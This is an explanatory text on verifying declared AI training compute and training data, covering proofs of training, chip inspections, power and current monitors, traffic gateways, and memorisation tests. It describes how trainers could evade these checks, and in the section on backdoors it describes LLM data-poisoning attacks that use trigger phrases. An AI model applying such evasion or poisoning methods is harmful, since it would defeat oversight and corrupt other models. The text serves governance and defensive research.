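A trainer who reports that a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations leaves a regulator with up to four claims to check:

- the declared run used at least that much compute;
- the declared run used no more than that;
- the cluster did nothing else during that time;
- the trainer used no other cluster.

A rule that limits compute depends mainly on trainers using no more compute than they declare. Overstatement also matters, because a trainer can cite an inflated figure to account for chip time used for something else.

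Baker and colleagues divide the problem by where a violation could happen. The verifier has to check that declared uses of compute are accurate, that declared clusters have no undeclared uses, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The first check covers both claims about the size of the run. A trainer could also stay under the limit in each place but exceed it in total, for example by combining spare time in a declared data center with a small hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest making each check sensitive to violations half as large as the overall limit.

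Proofs of training help with only part of this:

| Claim | Does a clean spot-check support it? | Does a proof of every step support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The run used at least the declared compute | Yes, except for a small share of steps | Yes |
| The run used no more | No | Yes, if the starting weights were untrained |
| The cluster ran nothing else | No | No |
| The trainer used no other cluster | No | No |

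A proof of fine-tuning supports claims about that stage only, and a proof of a test score supports none of the four.

### Why extra compute is harder to rule out than missing compute

Suppose the claimed 9 × 10²⁴ operations were spread evenly over a million steps. If 459 randomly chosen steps all pass inspection, the verifier can be 99 percent confident that the run performed at least 99 percent of the operations, or about 8.9 × 10²⁴. One undetected fabricated step would inflate the total by only a millionth.

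The same sample sets no upper limit on the compute used. The weights at the end of a segment don't show how many updates produced them, so the attack Berghoff describes can hide a long stretch of secret training in one unchecked segment.

If the run has 1,000 segments, each should contain 1,000 steps. A trainer could log 1,000 steps for a segment that really contained 1.2 million, which would bring the total to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the declared figure. A verifier who reruns 100 of the 1,000 segments will miss the false one nine times out of ten. Each invented step overstates the total by only one step's compute, but a trainer can hide any amount of extra compute in a single false segment. A spot-check can therefore show that a run crossed a legal threshold, but not that it stayed below one.

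Checking every segment solves this problem for the declared run, provided the segments join up and the starting weights are random. The running operation counter that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would then give a reliable total.

Even the lower limit needs care, because a valid record shows that somebody did the computation, but not on which chips or when. A trainer could submit the same work twice to account for two blocks of chip time, or declare code that contains computations the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicate submissions and inspecting the code for operations that have no effect on the result. They expect these operations to be the harder problem.

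### Compute outside the declared run

A complete proof of a run covers the path from the starting weights to the finished model. It doesn't cover the experiments a trainer used to choose the settings, failed runs, or other models trained on the same chips. It also takes the dataset as given, so it leaves out any compute used to produce the data.

Even a flawless proof of a training run doesn't cover the compute used to generate its training data, which can be most of the total. Suppose a trainer uses a teacher model with 405 billion parameters to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the student's run takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, and a proof of that run would cover only those. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher needs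 about 8 × 10²³ to produce the dataset, 17 times as much as the student's training. If the teacher is Llama 3.1 405B, its own training took another 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as well as pretraining, toward the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A trainer therefore can't show that a model is below the threshold by proving only its final run. The United States also had a reporting rule for a time, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Both rules rely on developers to report their own totals, so a developer who leaves out a stage of the work can report too low a figure without falsifying any training step.

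### Inspecting random chips

A proof of training starts with a run that the trainer has declared. Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts with the chips, so it could also reveal runs that the trainer never mentioned. Much of the later work on verifying compute builds on it. The scheme has four parts:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The trainer stores the weights, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts.
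2. For every hash, the trainer submits a record of the training run that produced those weights.
3. The verifier spot-checks these records, using methods like Proof-of-Learning.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of the trainer's chips. They confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and compare the stored hashes with the ones the trainer reported.

A hidden run would leave hashes that match no declared record. The verifier needs a complete list of the trainer's chips to draw a representative sample, so Shavit also proposes tracking chips from the factory onward.

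The number of inspections follows from the same reasoning as the number of steps in a spot-check. Let q be the share of the trainer's chips that took part in the hidden run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the number of days. A randomly chosen chip exposes the run only if it took part and saved at least one snapshot, which has a probability of q·(1 − e^(−fT)). For a detection probability p, inspectors therefore need to examine about

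s ≈ ln(1−p) / ln(1 − q·(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips. Suppose a trainer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly continues a run for another 10²⁵ operations beyond the legal limit within 30 days. At full speed, this takes nearly 4 percent of the chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have saved at least one by the end. About 60 inspections that month would then catch the trainer with 90 percent probability.

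Only snapshots taken after the run crossed the limit are evidence of a violation, because the trainer could have stopped legally before then. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Shavit estimated that policing runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips. This assumes a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the inspections if the speed per chip were the same.

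The guarantee covers only chips that take part in the scheme, and many older chips lack the necessary security hardware. Shavit also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Baker and colleagues later included on-chip logging as one of six approaches to verification, but they expect skilled attackers could get around the security features of current chips. Several newer projects instead use off-chip devices that the trainer can't reprogram.

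### Accounting for everything a cluster did

To show that a cluster ran only the declared work, the verifier can compare the total computation its chips performed with the amount that the declared work accounts for. Spot-checks give a lower limit on the declared work, but the total is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues note that a chip can use anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the workload, hardware and software. If declared runs account for 40 percent of a cluster's capacity, the chips may have spent the rest of the time waiting for data or training another model.

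A power meter narrows this down less than one might expect. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's clock speed. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, so the same energy use is compatible with very different amounts of work. They calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter would fail to exclude, as a multiple of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. Each row below adds an assumption to those above it:

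| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden compute the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the transformer layers tested | 0.071 |
| The idle power of a chip that is in use | 0.059 |

The first value is above 1 because hidden work in 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. These are worst-case limits, but in one experiment the researchers hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

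Re-execution substantially lowers the limit on hidden computation, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1 as a fraction of capacity, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe clock speed. If the single-chip figures held for a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁶ operations over some period, a limit of 0.34 would allow a hidden run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU threshold, while a limit of 0.059 would allow one of 5.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Nobody has yet extended the calculation to a whole facility.

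A meter may be more useful for detecting whether training is happening. In a large run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. With a full day of data, it found at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. The detector also responds to other loads with a similar rhythm, and it has not been tested on data from a real data center.

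### Checking declared work against a chip's current

Measurements at the chip are more detailed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 running training, inference and other programs. A classifier trained on labelled examples identified these categories with 97 percent accuracy on model families it had not seen. When training was disguised in one way that the examples did not include, the classifier detected only 48 to 88 percent of it, although a second test raised this to at least 98 percent.

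In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on declared work, in this case inference and idling, with no examples of forbidden work. The detector flagged any five-second window that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows with hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

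These results come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this detector. The false alarm rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours would also be a problem at scale, because 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Only about half an hour of the false alarm test covered inference, and the rest was idle time, so the rate for a busy chip is very uncertain.

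The detector also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson used an incomplete set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so a verifier would have had no sign that it wasn't working. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly run known training to test the monitor.

The choice of declared work matters even more for proofs of training. Kimpson treated all training as forbidden, so the result applies to a cluster that has declared only inference. A verifier checking a declared training run needs to distinguish it from a longer run or a second one, and the experiment didn't test this.

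### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

A verifier could also record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and Cankaya's sealed-room system builds on it. The gateway hashes the traffic for later spot-checks. It also overwrites unused parts of the packet headers and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the trainer can't hide messages in the headers or the timing. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

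The gateway is mainly meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster, and it can't directly detect the work. The design also focuses on inference, where customers' requests come in and answers go out. During training, most traffic stays inside the cluster, so the gateway would record the dataset arriving and the model leaving, but not how many training steps happened in between. Cankaya and colleagues are developing separate taps for internal traffic.

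The researchers estimate that a trainer with a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences, so the trainer can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference could nearly eliminate this leak. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the gateway in hardware, although most of its components are already in commercial use.

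### Clusters that nobody declared

All these devices can monitor only known clusters. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

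*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a hidden run of 10²⁷ operations would take roughly 20,000 H100s two years and draw 32 megawatts. Satellites could probably find a site of that size. Scaled down proportionally, a run at the EU's threshold would need only a few hundred chips and less than a megawatt. A trainer could also divide the chips among many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally.

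Parshall examined whether the power grid would reveal such sites. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. If it had its own electricity meter, it would stand out because it runs day and night. Of 796 sampled buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had such a steady load. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, compared readings across its network to locate illegal cannabis farms and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

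A site behind the meter of a factory or another large customer is much harder to find. Grid data can only narrow down the possible hosts, which inspectors would then have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take around 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, about as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out. The estimate doesn't cover sites that generate their own electricity.

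## Which claims about data remain unverified

Suppose a trainer says they built a medical model from 10 million articles, all licensed from one publisher and free of patients' names. That statement contains four claims:

- the model trained on these articles;
- it trained on nothing else;
- the articles contain no patients' names;
- the articles came from that publisher.

Re-execution and proofs can test which articles went into the run and whether anything else did, but they can't show what the articles contain or where the trainer got them.

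A commitment fixes the bytes of the training data but doesn't show what they contain or where they came from. A Merkle root over 10 million files would be just as valid if the files were pirated or full of names. To check for names, someone has to read the files or run a classifier on them, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for randomly opened examples. Showing where the files came from requires evidence from outside the run. A publisher could sign each file on delivery, but the signature would show only who signed it. The source labels in the fine-tuning proofs of Akgül and colleagues are the trainer's own statements.

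### Testing whether the declared data were used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reported the first experiments on this problem. The trainer hands over the dataset, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other. Choi and colleagues wanted tests that required so little computation that a verifier could apply them to every segment and rerun the training for only a few.

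They start by taking away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both follow from a seed s, computed with a hash function H from the examples d₁ to dₐ:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The trainer picks the 32-bit number r, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. Changing a single character in one example changes the seed and completely reorders the data. A trainer can't swap in a more innocent dataset afterward, because the new dataset's order wouldn't match the checkpoints. They also can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they don't know what the weights will be when training reaches it.

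To check the order, the verifier uses the model's memory of recent examples. The memorisation score of an example d at weights W is

M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

where the validation examples are ones the trainer held back from training. A positive score means that the model predicts d better than comparable text it has never seen. In the experiments, the average score for a segment's examples peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them, then slowly declined.

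The verifier takes 1 percent of a segment's examples and measures how much their scores jumped between the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the declared order is wrong, each example has an even chance of jumping more than the median training example, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 would do so is about 1 in 25,000.

A similar comparison shows whether the trainer skipped some of the declared data. By definition, 10 percent of the validation examples fall in the lowest tenth of validation jumps. Suppose only 1 percent of a segment's examples fall in that range when the model trains on the whole segment. If the trainer skips half the segment, the figure rises to about 5.5 percent. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

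Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. The memorisation pattern appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia and was clearer in larger models, though it weakened toward the end of training as the learning rate fell.

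The tests exposed several kinds of forged records of GPT-2 runs. When the researchers joined two runs together, the model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join. When they faked checkpoints by averaging two sets of weights, the usual peak in memorization was missing. The test for skipped data consistently distinguished complete segments from those missing even a small part.

These tests add about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training. The verifier computes losses for four samples, each the size of 1 percent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example. The figure doesn't include rerunning segments, and rerunning one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6 percent.

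### Testing whether anything else was used

The memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, increasing its data by 50 percent with web text or by 5 percent with computer code. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and rerunning the segment confirmed the mismatch.

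A trainer can suppress that warning sign by leaving out as much declared data as they add. The test for skipped data may catch the omission unless it is small. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions in a few segments, so it can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. They say it can also miss small direct edits to the weights and a learning rate secretly lowered to disguise a large change. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. It also requires the verifier to see the data, weights and code.

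Later researchers confirmed the main gap. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, a trainer constrained only by the memorisation test tried to change chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B and succeeded 86 percent of the time, the same rate as with no check. The experiment tested only one component of the protocol by Choi and colleagues, which also reruns suspicious and randomly chosen segments. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found that the memorisation test can't reliably detect added data.

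One system records every update, hashes each batch and a small projection of the weights, and replays about 1 percent of updates during training. This added at most 19 percent to the training time of a model with 2 billion parameters. The system almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

In those tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If a trainer slips one undeclared document into each of 250 updates, replaying 1 percent of updates has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 1 percent if all the tampering fits into a single update. The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its output or extract its code.

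### What a clean sample of documents proves

Suppose the trainer used exactly the declared data, and the verifier wants to know whether any of it is forbidden. The dataset has 10 billion documents. The verifier opens 10,000 at random, runs a classifier on them, and finds nothing forbidden.

By the formula for sampled steps, if 3 in every 10,000 documents were forbidden, the sample would still have a 5 percent chance of being clean. A clean sample therefore lets the verifier be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of the dataset is forbidden. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, that could still be almost 3 million documents. If the classifier recognises only half of the forbidden material, the limit doubles to 6 million.

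This result may be enough for a rule about a dataset's overall make-up, such as a limit on the share of medical records, but it is of little use against a harm that a few hundred documents can cause.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of them trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that received half or twice as much text per parameter.

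Each poisoned document contained an excerpt from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 succeeded at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

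Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The size of the dataset therefore matters in a different way from the earlier calculations, where the share of false steps was fixed. With a fixed number of harmful documents, their share shrinks as the dataset grows, and the verifier has to open more documents to find one:

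| Documents in the dataset | Forbidden documents that 10,000 clean checks still allow | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 300 | about 12,000 |
| 100 million | about 30,000 | about 1.2 million |
| 10 billion | about 3 million | about 120 million |

The number of documents in the last column is always about 1.2 percent of the dataset. A verifier with direct access to the data could check that many documents, or scan all of them. In a protocol where the trainer has to prove the classifier's result for each opened document, 120 million proofs may be too many.

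Opening a poisoned document helps only if the verifier recognises the poison. The gibberish in these experiments would be easy to spot, but an attacker can choose something subtler. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data. The trainer may not know about the poison, since anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a training set. In that case, the trainer's declarations about the data and its sources are true, and even a proof of every training step would pass.

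If the trainer is the attacker, they can leave the poisoned documents out of the declared dataset, and the verifier has to find the false steps. A large batch has room for all 250 documents, but packing them together may weaken the attack. In experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack needed more poisoned documents in total when poisoned batches contained a high share of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the trainer would have to falsify more steps, unless they hide many updates inside one false segment, as in Berghoff's attack.

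The number 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Its study didn't test whether the backdoors survive safety training, but further training on clean data gradually weakened one that made the model switch languages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a different attack, which teaches a model to reproduce a fixed string, worked better as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but couldn't afford to test this.

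### Different data, nearly the same weights

In the cases above, a trainer could hide data only by falsifying a step or evading a classifier. Researchers studying data forging ask whether a trainer could instead find other data that would produce the same weights. A batch affects a training step only through its average gradient. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two with gradients of 0 and 4. If a trainer could match the average gradient for every weight in a real model, they could replace a batch of pirated text in the log with licensed text, and a rerun would still reproduce the recorded checkpoint.

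Researchers first studied forged training logs in connection with requests to delete personal data. Retraining a model without someone's records is expensive, so a trainer has a motive to forge a log that omits them. Thudi and others replaced each batch containing those records with the batch from the rest of the dataset that had the closest gradient, and the small remaining error looked like rounding noise. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) used such forged logs to deny that a model had trained on a particular example. If these forgeries passed verification, a training log could never prove that someone's data were absent.

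Baluta and others replied that recomputation on the same hardware and software should match exactly, and showed that the existing attacks couldn't achieve an exact match. But a verifier may not have the same hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured both kinds of error on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. The number format and the share of the batch that the trainer replaced made the biggest difference:

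| What the trainer replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or FP16 | at least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | BF16 | about 100 times as large |
| One example in 2,000 | 32-bit | 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in 100 | BF16 | about the same to 10 times as large |

So a verifier who knows the normal rounding error would catch most of these forgeries. The exception matters for copyright and privacy, because a single work or one person's record may be only one example in a large batch, and many trainers use BF16.

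Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In one of the tests, rerunning an image classifier on the same type of GPU gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, while a different GPU gave differences of up to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest trainer who used different hardware, and one who set it much higher would make forging easier. Exact replay across different chips, which OPEN-1B and CertiSum have demonstrated, removes the need for a tolerance, so a dishonest trainer would need a forgery that matches exactly.

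Suliman and colleagues showed that perfect forgeries can exist. For fully connected networks, no two different single examples give the same gradient, but under certain conditions infinitely many batches of several examples do. Most of these batches consist of arbitrary numbers, though, and a verifier would reject an "image" whose values aren't valid pixels. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible but haven't proved it.

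Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, looked at how common forgeries are. They considered all the data points whose gradient lies within ε of a target and showed that the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. An ordinary data point is therefore extremely unlikely to work as a forgery by chance. Dixit and colleagues conclude that forged data would have to be highly unusual, so statistical tests could expose them. But a set can be tiny and still be easy to find for someone who knows how to search. The theorems also treat data as points in a continuous space, which doesn't describe text.

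All these attacks rewrite the log after training. A trainer couldn't pick replacement batches to fit existing weights if they had to commit to the dataset before training and derive the data order from its hash, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues. Forging is therefore mainly a threat to records produced later, such as for a lawsuit or a deletion request. Researchers have also begun to build defences into proofs of deletion. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a zero-knowledge system for such proofs, includes countermeasures against two of the known search methods.

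### Proving that a work was not used

A trainer would have to account for every training step to prove that a model did not train on a particular novel. A novel of 100,000 words fits easily into one batch of a large run, so auditors who check 459 random steps in a million-step run would find that batch in about one of every 2,000 audits. Suliman and colleagues likewise note that proving what a model trained on means recomputing every step. The proof would also have to cover the starting weights and any other model that generated training text, since either could have been trained on the book.

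Even with a complete and honest list of the training data, it can be hard to check whether a particular work is in it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a cryptographic proof that no deleted record is among the records used. The proof compares hashes, so changing one comma in a novel would prevent a match. Liu and Sharma's system can search for shorter fragments, but it also looks for exact matches, so neither method would detect a translation or a detailed plot summary. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved problems how to prove that particular licensed works were excluded.

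The novelist could instead try to show, without the trainer's help, that the model did train on her book. A common approach, membership inference, looks for signs such as an unusually low loss on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that such signs can't be convincing evidence. To know whether the loss is unusually low, she would need to know what it would have been without her book, and nobody will train a second frontier model to find out. Comparing it with the loss on newer books doesn't settle this, because they differ in subject and language. Even an unpublished draft is a poor comparison, since reviews and quotations of the published version may have entered the training data without the book itself.

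Authors can get sound evidence that a model trained on their work if they prepare before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model never trained on that number, the chance that the model ranks it among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possible numbers is at most one in a million. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes a similar test in which the owner makes two marked copies of a work and publishes one at random. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, or getting the model to reproduce a long passage. These methods can show that a model trained on a work, but they can't rule it out. If the newspaper's number ranks no higher than chance, the model may still have trained on the article without remembering the number.
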